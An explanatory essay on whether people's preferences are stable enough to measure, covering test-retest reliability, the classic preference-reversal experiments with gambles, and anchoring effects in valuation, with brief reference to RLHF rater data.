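# Whether people's objectives are stable enough to measure

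## What it takes for an objective to be measurable

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them, watching them choose, or having them put a price or a score on something. Economists use it to value clean air and wetlands, and pollsters use it to report public opinion. AI companies use it to train chatbots to give the kind of response that human raters prefer when they compare two. All of them assume that people have fairly steady preferences and that their answers reflect them. For about sixty years, psychologists and survey researchers have collected evidence against that assumption. People often answer differently when someone words the question another way, asks again later, or shows them a result.

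Suppose a man asks a travel agent for "the cheapest flight" to Lisbon. The agent finds one for $410 with a 19-hour layover. He turns it down and pays $470 for one with a two-hour stop. His objective, the thing he is trying to bring about, is to be at his sister's wedding on Saturday without spending more than he has to. The flight is a means to that. His preference is a ranking, the $470 flight above the $410 one, and it depends on both his objective and what he believes about the two flights. He didn't mention travel time in his request, but he used it as a criterion, a standard for judging whether a result is good, when he turned down the first flight for taking too long.

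A man who asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, then turns it down because of a nineteen-hour layover, may not have changed his objective. He may have assumed that all flights to Lisbon take about the same time, in which case "cheapest" was a sensible shorthand and only his belief has changed. Telling a changed belief from a changed objective takes experiments designed for the purpose. Or he may not have known how much he minds airports at night until he pictured nineteen hours in one. Either way, an agent that recorded his objective as "minimise the fare" would have been wrong from the start and would have bought the wrong ticket.

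### Whether there is anything there to measure

In 1990, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used an old story about three baseball umpires to describe three views of people's values. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On that view, values exist the way body temperature does, and people report them as best they can, possibly with a bias. Another calls them as they are. On that view, people know their own values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says pitches "ain't nothing till I call them". On that view, which is called constructive, people commonly make up their values when asked. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence fitted the constructive view best. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995), a review of the field, opens with the same story.

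How to measure values depends on which view is right. If values are like temperature, a better instrument can correct a bad reading. If people know their values as they know the multiplication table, any clear question will do. But if asking the question creates the value, there is no prior value for a better instrument to measure. Slovic quotes a conclusion he reached with Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein that designers of surveys that put a money value on the environment should work as architects building a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists uncovering one.

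Slovic limited this claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and environmental policies. Some researchers think the claim is overstated even for these options. *The Synthesis of Preference* discusses Itamar Simonson's argument that many demonstrations that preferences are constructed could result from the methods used, combined with people's difficulty in judging absolute values. For example, a traveller who cannot say what avoiding a layover is worth in dollars may still know that he dislikes layovers more than middle seats.

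Part of the disagreement is over what it means for a preference to be "constructed". *Values and preferences* (Warren, McGraw and Van Boven, 2011) distinguishes two senses: the preference changes with the context, or the person works it out when choosing. All preferences are constructed in the first sense, they argue, because context affects nearly every part of judgment. Construction in the second sense is a matter of degree, and the useful question is how much calculation a person does. The two senses are easy to separate. Someone who values his time at $20 an hour can work out on the spot that a $60 saving isn't worth seventeen extra hours of waiting, and he will get the same answer every time. Someone who always takes the window seat at night and the aisle seat by day has a preference that varies with context, but he doesn't calculate anything.

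Neither traveller's objective is hard to measure. Measurement becomes difficult with a narrower kind of dependence, where the answer varies with how the question is asked. Theories of rational choice rule this out by a principle of invariance, which Slovic splits in two. Description invariance requires that a person's ranking of the options stay the same under equivalent descriptions of them. Procedure invariance requires that it stay the same under equivalent methods of asking. Weighing has the second property, since the same object comes out heavier whether the two are compared on a pan balance or weighed in turn on a sliding scale. Preferences often lack it, most famously when people choose one bet and then put a higher price on the other. In such cases, the question of which bet a person prefers has no answer unless the method of asking is specified.

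### Reliability, and what averaging can repair

The other property a measurement needs is that it comes out about the same when someone repeats it. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's answers to the same question on two occasions. The standard model behind it, which Matheson (2019), in *We need to talk about reliability*, sets out, treats each answer as a stable part T plus a random error E. Reliability is the share of the variation between answers that comes from the stable part:

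$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If T does not change and the errors are independent, the correlation between answers on the two occasions equals this ratio, because T is then the only thing the two sets of answers share.

Suppose many travellers rate, from 0 to 100, how much they mind a long layover. If the variance of their stable views is 60 and the variance of the error is 40, reliability is 60/(60+40), or 0.60. If each person answers four times and the answers are averaged, the variance of the stable views stays at 60, but independent errors partly cancel and their variance falls from 40 to 10. Reliability rises to 60/70, or about 0.86.

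The ratio also depends on how much the people answering differ from one another. Matheson gives the example of a bathroom scale, which can always tell a brick from a feather but can't reliably tell one brick from another. If the travellers nearly all agreed about layovers, so that Var(T) were 10, the same question with the same error would have a reliability of 10/50, or 0.20, even though each person would be exactly as steady as before. So a low correlation can mean either that individuals waver or that they resemble one another.

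Averaging cannot remove a shift that the question causes. Suppose the wording mentions "a night on an airport floor" and adds 15 points to everyone's rating. Each answer is now T + 15 + E. Averaging more answers shrinks E but leaves the 15 points unchanged. Adding a constant to every score also doesn't change the correlation between occasions, so reliability stays at 0.60 and the shift goes unnoticed.

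Wording causes a bigger problem when it affects some people more than others. Suppose 20 of the 60 units of "stable" variance reflect how strongly each person responds to that phrase. Repeating the same question still gives a correlation of 0.60, because the phrase affects each person the same way again. A differently worded question with an equally large but unrelated wording effect shares only the other 40 units with the original, so the two versions correlate at 0.40. The 0.20 difference comes from how people respond to the phrase, and researchers can detect it only by varying the wording.

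Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise this point against the standard way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to predict raters' judgments and the chatbot learns to score well on that model. Averaging over many raters cancels random error, which is the usual defence of the method, but they argue that some of the inconsistency depends on the conditions under which raters are asked. They add that raters' scores can be consistent and still measure different things. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may give the same scores when retested, so repeating the questions would not expose the difference.

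### Four explanations of a changed answer

When someone gives one answer and later another, the difference may reflect random error, construction, discovery or real change. A single pair of answers is consistent with all four explanations, but they predict different patterns across several people, occasions or wordings.

If people's answers change because of random error, their underlying views are steady. Changes go in both directions, the group average stays the same, and the correlation between answers on two occasions is about the same after a month as after a week. Answers change most often when the options are close. Someone who picks option A 95% of the time will give different answers on two occasions about one time in ten, while someone who picks it 60% of the time will do so nearly half the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of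 AI responses twice, three days apart. Their answers roughly fit this pattern, as the choices they had marked "much better" were more consistent than those they had marked "slightly better".

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison around 6–20% of the time, and more often when they found the comparison hard. They treat this link with difficulty as a sign of something beyond random noise. But random error around a fixed view would also produce more changes on hard comparisons, so the link is not evidence against it.

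When people construct a preference on the spot, their answers depend on how the question is worded. If two randomly chosen groups get equivalent questions in different words, their average answers will differ in the direction the wording predicts, though answers to the same wording may be quite repeatable. When survey respondents have no view at all, their answers, which survey researchers call non-attitudes, look more like random error on a retest, with hardly any stable part. The line between having no view and constructing one is blurry, and Ghafouri and colleagues draw it by content. Nobody has much of a preference about a routine greeting, so wildly different ratings of one suggest that the raters had no preference to report. Varying ratings of a chatbot's neutral reply to a controversial question may instead reflect constructed preferences, since the same rater can reasonably find the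 reply balanced on one day and evasive on another.

Discovery means that the person had a settled taste and did not yet know it. Charles Plott gave this idea its usual name, the discovered preference hypothesis. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Sugden (2024) summarises it as the claim that people show all sorts of biases in an unfamiliar task but, with enough experience and incentive, arrive at choices that reflect stable underlying preferences. Their answers should therefore change less over time and eventually stop changing. People who started from different wordings should also converge on the same answers, which construction gives no reason to expect. Jacobson, Delaney and Moenig (2014) formalised the hypothesis in choice theory and derived a further prediction. People learn their preferences for common items quickly, so those preferences should look stable from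 early on, and the instability should be mostly in preferences for rare and risky items. Our traveller would be discovering a preference if one bad night in an airport taught him to always ask about layovers.

Ratings that drift in one direction are not enough to establish that an annotator has learned something. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) collected a second round of ratings six months after the first and found moderate agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements count for more). The annotator lowered several high ratings after looking closer and noticing a misused cane or an implausible assistive device, which the paper considers consistent with learning. That may be right, since the mistakes were real. But high first ratings also tend to fall when nobody has learned anything.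 With a correlation of 0.60 between rounds and an unchanged spread, an image that scored 10 points above average the first time will on average score only 6 above it the second, because part of the original 10 was luck. Low first ratings tend to rise for the same reason. Learning to be stricter should also lower the ratings as a whole, and a few revised examples cannot show whether that happened.

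The remaining possibility is real change, where the person wanted one thing then and wants another now. In that case, answers given close together in time agree more than answers given far apart, and the new answer stays the same when the question is reworded. Related answers should change too. A man who has stopped caring about money will change more than his choice of flight. Asking on only two occasions cannot separate real change from random error, since both lower the correlation between answers. Three occasions are enough if we assume that the question is equally reliable each time and that each change builds on the last. Suppose the correlation is 0.54 between the first and second occasions, 0.54 between the second and third, and 0.486 between the first and third. Multiplying the two neighbouring correlations and dividing by the distant one gives a reliability of 0.60. The stable parts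 of the answers must then correlate at 0.90 from one occasion to the next. In this example, most of the inconsistency is random error, and the real change is slow. Keswani and colleagues found a slight sign of such change in the kidney study, where the decision rules they fitted to each person's sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12).

Discovery and real change can leave identical records, since in both the answer changes and then stays the same. Someone who had discovered what they wanted would say of the old answer, "I never really wanted that", while someone whose objective had changed would say, "I did want it, at the time". One way to tell these apart is to show people both of their answers. Sugden prints a 2015 email in which Daniel Kahneman describes doing this informally. People asked whether they would replace a lost theatre ticket often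 said no. When then asked whether they would still buy a ticket after losing the same amount in cash, they often switched to yes. People asked in the opposite order said they would buy a ticket both times. Kahneman inferred that people regarded the cash version as the truer guide to what they wanted. Another pair of questions described the same outcomes as lives saved or as lives lost. People who saw their conflicting answers to these were "dumbfounded" and had no sense that either was the real one, as we would expect if their preferences were constructed.

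This is suggestive, but it is one man's recollection of informal trials. Sugden doubts that it generalises, because people's judgment of which answer expresses their true self may itself depend on the context in which they are asked. Still, the person's own account seems hard to do without. Some of the kidney participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what they thought mattered. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices, even over many sessions, don't contain enough information to decide between such explanations.

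### Stable enough for what

How reliable a measurement of an objective must be depends on its use. An airline that wants to know how its passengers feel about layovers needs their average rating, while a travel agent needs to know how one particular customer feels. In the earlier example, the error on one answer has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. By the formula Matheson gives for the smallest detectable difference, one person's rating has to move by about 17.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (at the usual 95% level). That change is more than twice the standard deviation of people's true views. For the average of 400 passengers, the figure is about 0.9 points.

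Rules of thumb for reliability follow the same logic. Matheson relays a recommendation of at least 0.7 for scales used in basic research. Where important decisions depend on the result, the recommended minimum is 0.9, and 0.95 is considered adequate. Even at 0.9, the typical error on one score is almost a third of the standard deviation of all the scores. *PROMIS-deaf profile measure*, a study of health questionnaires in American Sign Language, set minimums of 0.70 for comparing groups and 0.90 for comparing individuals.

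Averaging over a group reduces only random error. If the airline's questionnaire mentions the airport floor, the average will be off by the full 15 points, and surveying more passengers will only make the airline more confident in the wrong number. Someone who needs only an average can therefore tolerate very unstable individual answers, but has to worry about the wording as much as anyone.

If one answer has a reliability of 0.60, the travel agent would have to average six answers from her customer to reach 0.90, and thirteen to reach 0.95. Those figures assume independent errors, which is unlikely if she repeats the question in one afternoon, because he will remember his earlier answers. She would probably learn more by showing him the 19-hour layover, though she would then have to work out whether his reaction reflected an aim he already had or one he formed on seeing it.

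## Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

If a person would rather have A than B, they should also put a higher price on A. Economists assume this whenever they treat prices as evidence of preferences. In the late 1960s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, found that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the chances of winning, while the prices they put on bets depended mostly on the amounts of money at stake. This suggested that the assumption might fail for gambles, and that two bets could be designed so that people would choose one but ask more money for the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this in three experiments, reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971).

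### One reversal, step by step

In one of their pairs, the first bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Researchers call the first kind a P-bet, for its high probability of winning, and the second a $-bet, for its large payoff.

A bet's expected value is its average payoff per play over a very long run. The P-bet's is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the $-bet's is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. Someone who cared only about this average would value the P-bet one cent more than the $-bet.

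A student sees the two bets side by side and picks the P-bet. About an hour later, the experimenter tells him that he owns a ticket to play the P-bet and asks for the lowest price at which he would sell it. He says $3.88. When asked the same about the $-bet, he says $7.50. His prices imply that he prefers the $-bet by a wide margin, even though he chose the P-bet. These prices are illustrative but typical. In the first experiment, students on average priced P-bets 7 cents below their expected value and $-bets $3.56 above it.

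Anyone who stood by all three answers could lose money without playing either bet, through what economists call a money pump. He buys the $-bet for $7.50, which he said it was worth to him. He prefers the P-bet, so he swaps. He then sells the P-bet for $3.88, the price he named. He now has no bet and $3.62 less than he started with, and his answers give him no reason to refuse the same trades again.

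### Students, casino players and economists

In the first experiment, 173 male students made imaginary choices and named imaginary selling prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed six pairs of bets, and 127 students priced the $-bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the P-bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the $-bet and pricing the P-bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

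In their second experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 74 students for the most they would pay to play each bet, instead of the least they would sell it for. People ask more as sellers than they offer as buyers, so Lichtenstein and Slovic expected buying prices to curb the overpricing of $-bets and reduce the reversals. The reversals did become less common, and the average price of a $-bet fell to slightly below its expected value. Opposite reversals became more common.

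The third experiment was meant to rule out carelessness. Only 14 students took part, one at a time, and they played the bets for money. Each made every choice three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them. The experimenter collected selling prices with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, in which the student names a price and a roulette wheel then generates an offer. If the offer is at least as high as his price, he sells at the offer. Otherwise he plays the bet. Exaggerating can only hurt him, because if a bet is worth $4 to him and he asks for $6, he has to turn down an offer of $5.

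*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972), published as a journal article the following year, reports that the reversals also persisted in a casino. Lichtenstein and Slovic set up a computer and a roulette wheel in the balcony of the Four Queens in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game. Forty-four people finished it, including seven casino dealers. They played with chips they had bought themselves, worth 5 to 25 cents each, and the largest loss was $82.75.

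| Who answered | Prices and stakes | Of P-bet choices, share where the $-bet got the higher price | Of $-bet choices, share where the P-bet got the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students with analysed answers | buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students | selling, real money | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players | selling, real money | 81% | 10% |

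The casino game also included losing bets, which were mirror images of the winning ones. These help to exclude a dull explanation of the whole effect, that people inflate selling prices out of habit, or because a high price makes it likelier that they get to play. With a losing bet, the player pays the dealer to take it away. Habitual inflation would make the large-loss bet look better than it should. What the players did was offer too much to be rid of it. When they had chosen the $-bet over the P-bet from a losing pair, they went on to price the P-bet higher 76% of the time. (This excludes a good many pairs, 182 out of 530, mostly because a player had given one losing bet a positive price and the other a negative one.)

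David Grether and Charles Plott, the economist who named the discovered preference hypothesis, expected the effect to shrink or vanish under proper economic controls. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Grether and Plott, 1979) tested explanations that would have let economists ignore it. People might not have bothered to think about imaginary money, or winnings from early bets might have made them bolder later. Grether and Plott therefore paid people for one round, drawn at random, so that any answer could count and winnings would not accumulate. The reversals persisted, and they were more frequent when money was at stake.

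### Why a price favours the long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win, because it is already in dollars, and then adjusts downward crudely for everything else. Some students subtracted a constant, and others multiplied the prize by the chance of winning it and ignored the loss. A P-bet needs hardly any adjustment, since a 99% chance of $4 is worth nearly $4. A $-bet needs a large adjustment, but people adjust too little, so they price it too high. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point, because they can compare each feature of one bet directly with the same feature of the other.

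The second experiment had 49 pairs of bets, enough to check which features mattered for choices and which for prices. The more the $-bet's prize exceeded the P-bet's, the more students priced the $-bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this difference had almost no correlation with how many chose the P-bet (−0.03). The gap between the two possible losses correlated at 0.82 with choices but made no difference to which bet got the higher price. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people use a single scale of value both to choose between bets and to price them.

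The casino report also suggested a more general idea, that people give a feature more weight when it is in the same units as their answer. This is now called scale compatibility. Prices and payoffs are both in dollars, so payoffs get more weight when people price bets than when they choose between them. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) later made this idea central to their explanation in *The causes of preference reversal*.

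Someone can choose one bet and price the other higher just because he gives the chance of winning more weight when choosing than when pricing, even if the bets stay the same and he misreads nothing. As a toy example, suppose he scores a bet by multiplying the prize by the chance of winning raised to some power, where a higher power makes the chance matter more. The P-bet offers a 0.8 chance of £12 and the $-bet a 0.25 chance of £50, with nothing to lose on either. If the power is 1.6 when he chooses, the P-bet scores 8.4 and the $-bet 5.4, so he takes the P-bet. If it drops to 0.5 when he names a price, the P-bet scores 10.7 and the $-bet 25, so he prices the $-bet higher.

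If the compatibility explanation is right, asking for answers in probabilities should weaken the bias towards payoffs. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) tested this on 60 people. In the usual task, a person owned a bet and named a cash price for it. In the other, a person owned some cash and named the chance of winning a given prize that would persuade them to give up the cash. A random draw settled the trade in both tasks. Cash answers reversed the preference shown in direct choices in about 48% of cases, and probability answers did so in about 27%. Changing the units therefore reduced reversals, but more than half of them remained.

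The people who answered in probabilities were not thinking more clearly, either, since they more often broke elementary rules, such as the rule that an 85% chance of $12 is worth more than a 78% chance of $12. Collins and James conclude that a task only needs to resemble choosing more closely to get rid of reversals, even if people don't do it well.

### Is it the choices or the prices?

A reversal has two possible sources, with different consequences for measurement. The first is that the prices are accurate but the choices form a cycle. Someone might prefer the $-bet to £10, £10 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. Regret theory, in which people consider how bad they would feel about the option they gave up, allows such cycles. If this explanation is right, people have definite preferences and report them correctly, but the preferences can't be ranked. The other possibility is that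 the choices are consistent with a ranking and the prices are inaccurate.

Tversky and colleagues separated these by adding a sum of cash, X, between the two prices. Suppose a woman chooses the P-bet over the $-bet, but prices the P-bet at £9 and the $-bet at £14. With X set at £10, she then chooses between £10 and each bet in turn.

| £10 or the $-bet? | £10 or the P-bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
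| $-bet | £10 | The choices go in a circle, and the prices agree with them |
| £10 | £10 | She overpriced the $-bet |
| $-bet | P-bet | She underpriced the P-bet |
| £10 | P-bet | She did both |

In the second row, for instance, she said that the $-bet was worth £14 and then chose £10 over it. In her choices, she ranked £10 above the P-bet and the P-bet above the $-bet. This order is consistent, and only the £14 valuation conflicts with it.

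Nearly two-thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the $-bet alone, and at most a tenth from circular choices. In the remaining quarter or so, people underpriced the P-bet, with or without overpricing the other. Tversky and colleagues found a similar pattern with delayed payments, where people often choose the smaller, sooner sum and then put a higher cash value on the larger, later one. They attributed 55% of these reversals to overpricing the later payment and 15% to circular choices, while the remaining 30% involved underpricing the sooner payment. This was the accepted diagnosis for about thirty years.

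Loomes and Pogrebna (2015), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, point out that the 1990 study never rewarded accurate prices. If the pricing task counted, the participant simply played whichever bet he had priced higher. This avoided some objections to the roulette-wheel procedure, but if he priced one bet at £9, he would play the other whether he priced it at £14 or £40. Since participants had no reason to get the size of a price right, it is risky to conclude that a price was too high.

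Li and Loomes (2022) raise two more objections in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*. Because the experimenters fixed X in advance, it often fell outside the gap between a person's two prices, and the test had to discard just under half of the reversals with bets and almost two-thirds of those with delayed payments. The test can also detect mispricing in only one direction for each option, overpricing for the $-bet and underpricing for the P-bet. If the woman's choices would show that the P-bet is worth £6 to her, then her price of £9 is too high, but she takes the £10 either way, so the test records her price as correct.

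Li and Loomes ran the delayed-payment study again with one pair, £1,600 in a year and a half or £2,500 in five years. On four separate occasions, everyone compared each payment with eleven immediate sums between £400 and £1,400. They also valued each payment directly four times. Li and Loomes could work out a cash value for each payment from the comparisons. Reversals were about as common as in 1990, even after allowing for how much people's answers varied. But people valued both payments higher than their own choices implied, and a substantial part of the effect came from choices that really were circular.

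This method is better than the 1990 one, though it covers only one pair of hypothetical payments. It undermines the old diagnosis for delayed payments. For bets, the best evidence, from the experiments described next, still points to the prices as the cause.

### Whether random error is enough

The kidney study in the previous section showed that people answer inconsistently even when the question doesn't change, so some reversals must be slips. Could all of them be slips?

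Lichtenstein and Slovic took this up in 1971 with a simple model. Suppose that a share p of people truly prefer the P-bet, and that everyone sometimes errs, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Write a and d for the shares of answers in which choice and price agree on the P-bet and on the $-bet. Write b for the share with the usual reversal and c for the share with the opposite one. Whatever the two error rates are, the model implies

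$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

In the first experiment a was 0.085, b 0.425, c 0.031 and d 0.459, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when opinion splits evenly, so no combination of true preferences and errors of this kind could produce those answers. The other two experiments also gave values above 0.25.

The model assumes, however, that a slip is equally likely whichever bet a person prefers, and there is good reason to think it isn't. In the opening example, a sensible price for the P-bet has to be below $4, while a price for the $-bet can be as high as $16. Someone who is merely unsure what the bets are worth therefore has far more room to overprice the $-bet. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Maxwell Smith made this argument in 1986.

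Loomes and Pogrebna show that noise can create lopsided patterns even in plain choices. Suppose 100 people are each equally likely to choose either bet and value both, on average, at the same sum, but their valuations of the $-bet vary more. Offered a sure amount slightly above that sum, each has a 27% chance of still picking the $-bet and a 7% chance of still picking the P-bet. About 13 of the 100 will then make circular choices in the usual direction (0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5) and about 3 in the other (0.07 × 0.73 × 0.5). The difference would be statistically significant on a standard test, although nobody has circular preferences.

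Researchers can get round this by repeating each question often enough to see the noise. In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, 184 people at the University of Warwick faced the two bets from the toy calculation above, a 0.8 chance of £12 and a 0.25 chance of £50. They chose between the bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and sure sums from £4 to £11, four times per sum, which let Loomes and Pogrebna infer a value for each bet without asking anyone to state one. Finally, participants stated a value for each bet four times by moving a slider. The slider always began at zero, the wording did not mention buying or selling, and one randomly drawn answer could be played for money.

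When the values came from choices, 13 of the 184 people showed a reversal, 12 of them in the usual direction. When the same people stated values directly, 118 did, 117 of them in the usual direction. Of those 117, 102 had picked the P-bet on all eight occasions. 85 people valued the $-bet at more than £12, the most the P-bet could pay, but chose the P-bet every time.

Random error cannot explain that. Someone who picks the same bet eight times out of eight isn't wavering, and random mistakes wouldn't split 117 to 1. The stated values did vary, much more for the $-bet (the typical person's four answers had a standard deviation of £2.89) than for the P-bet (£0.58), but they varied around amounts that contradicted the choices. Loomes and Pogrebna describe the answers as highly regular within choosing and within valuing, and think that the two tasks evoke very different mental processes. This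 is the pattern the previous section called construction, with repeatable answers to each question and a gap between the questions. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which task reveals the true preference, and the data don't settle it.

Noise explains some of the remaining reversals. Collins and James fitted a model of random choice to each of their participants. It predicted the reversals fairly well when people gave their answers as probabilities. When they answered in cash, it predicted roughly the right total, 41% against an observed 48%, but it also predicted that the two kinds of reversal would be about equally common, when the observed split was 45 to 3. Error can explain how often people contradict themselves, but something about pricing must explain why they nearly always do so in the same direction.

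Response times offer another way to tell a slip from a real cycle. People decide quickly when one option is clearly better for them and slowly when it is close, so response times give information about strength of preference that choices alone do not. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Michele Garagnani, 2022) used them to show that noise around an orderly preference could not explain a sizeable proportion of circular choices. Loomes and Pogrebna's data also contain a small surplus of cycles in the usual direction, so there is probably a modest amount of real intransitivity for bets too, though far too little to account for 117 people.

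Recent work suggests that pricing goes wrong because it is complex. Putting a cash value on a gamble means combining several numbers into one, which is hard even for someone with no feelings about risk. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Ryan Oprea had people value lotteries and also riskless "mirrors" of them, which were described in the same piecemeal way but paid the expected value for certain. People misvalued the mirrors in much the same pattern as the lotteries. If this result holds up, an inflated price for a long shot may have little to do with a taste for long shots. But Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) replied that the resemblance came largely from participants who had misunderstood the task.

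People may also vary their answers on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same question several times in a row and told them it was being repeated. Many still gave different answers, mostly when neither option was clearly better, and some even paid to have a coin decide. Neither forgetting nor learning can explain this. If only one answer will count, a person who picks each bet half the time has in effect given himself an even chance of playing each, and he may want exactly that. Averaging his answers won't reveal his "real" favourite, because he doesn't have one. The possibility of deliberate mixing makes the steadiness of the Warwick participants more informative, since most of those who reversed didn't mix at all when choosing.

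### What trading does to the effect

Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, replaced the lone seller and his roulette wheel with markets in which several people traded. According to Collins and James, this reduced the number of reversals. In some other experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals ran about equally in both directions, as we would expect if trading had removed the bias from prices but not ordinary error.

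When reversals become less common in a market, prices have moved closer to choices, but this doesn't show that either has moved closer to a settled preference. A market shows a trader what others are paying, so he can bring his price into line with theirs without learning anything about his own taste. Collins and James also found that fewer reversals can go with more mistakes of other kinds. Showing that traders had learned what they really want would take a further test, for instance whether those who started from different prices end up at the same one because of what they learned about the bet.

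### What a reversal reveals about an objective

All the people in these experiments consistently preferred more money to less and winning to losing. The rate at which they traded a better chance of winning against a bigger prize changed with the question they were asked. Few people have had any reason to settle on such a rate, and these bets were new to them, with expected values often only a few cents apart. This is about the hardest place to look for stable preferences, so not finding them here is weak evidence that people's larger aims are unstable too.

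Still, indifference between the bets is not enough to explain reversals. Although the bets were nearly equal in expected value, 65% of the students in the first experiment never marked a preference as "slight". When students chose the P-bet, the strength they reported averaged 3.10 on a four-point scale if they later reversed and 3.06 if they didn't, so a strong preference is evidently no sign that a person's prices will agree with their choice.

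Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed 11 of the 14 students from the third experiment, explained the contradiction in their answers, and pressed them harder and harder to fix it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after they had seen the money pump at work, and two never did, insisting that all their answers reflected how they felt. Those who changed an answer may have recognised that one answer better reflected what they wanted, or they may have tired of arguing with the experimenter. One student who understood the inconsistency said of his two ways of judging, "in terms of just betting, they're sound enough".

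He had a point, since only a few cents were at stake and nobody outside the laboratory was trying to run a money pump on him. The stakes are higher when an institution acts on one kind of answer. Loomes and Pogrebna worry about cost-benefit analysis, where governments use what people say they would pay as a guide to what they want. If reversals extend to things like environmental protection, a government could prioritize the projects with the highest stated values even though the same citizens would have picked different ones in a direct choice.

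## Arbitrary starting prices, and whether practice settles a valuation

People who overpriced long-shot bets probably started from the prize, which was part of the bet. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) gave people a starting number unrelated to the products for sale. Fifty-five MBA students looked at six products, including chocolates, wine and a cordless keyboard, with an average shop price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they stated the most they would pay for each one. Any of these answers could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

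Students whose numbers were above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one.

Psychologists call the influence of an irrelevant number anchoring. Ariely and colleagues call the pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the level of the prices is arbitrary while the differences between them make sense. They suggest that a buyer has a range in mind rather than a single price. Suppose a woman would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine, and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If she happens to accept the ordinary bottle at $25, she can hardly refuse the rare one at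 that price. Her later prices will be consistent with each other, but they might all have been lower if she had said no.

### Putting a price on a noise

People may partly remember the shop price of a keyboard, so most of the other experiments used a high-pitched scream played over headphones. It has no market price, and people could hear it before deciding what to charge for hearing it again. In one experiment, 132 people at MIT heard a 30-second sample. One group then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, another considered 50 cents, and a third considered no amount. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and repeated this until they had priced each duration three times. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for 40.

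All the groups asked for more money for longer sounds, and the ratios between their prices were about the same. We can write person i's price for a sound lasting t seconds as

$$\text{price}_i(t) = m_i \, v(t)$$

where v(t) is how bad the sound is relative to other durations and m is a multiplier that the anchor helps to set. On average, people asked for 28 cents for 10 seconds and 66 cents for 60 seconds, a ratio of about 2.3. The multiplier cancels out of that ratio. An economist who varied only the duration would get a tidy, believable curve and have no way of seeing that its height was partly an accident.

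In another experiment, the sounds were ten times as long and the anchor came from three digits of each student's social security number. Half the students priced the shortest sound first, and the other half priced the longest first.

| Order of pricing | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

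The two groups' opening prices were only $1.38 apart, although one was for a sound six times as long as the other. People then adjusted sensibly from their opening price, so each row looks reasonable by itself, but the two groups' final prices were $5.14 apart.

Ariely and colleagues tested whether people took the anchor as a hint about what the noise was worth. They had 44 students price three different sounds, considering 10 cents before the first, 50 before the second and 90 before the third, or the same amounts in reverse. By the last sound, everyone had considered the same three amounts. Those who had started at 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started at 10 asked for 45, even though they had just considered 90. The first number mattered more than the latest one, which is hard to explain if people were treating the numbers as hints.

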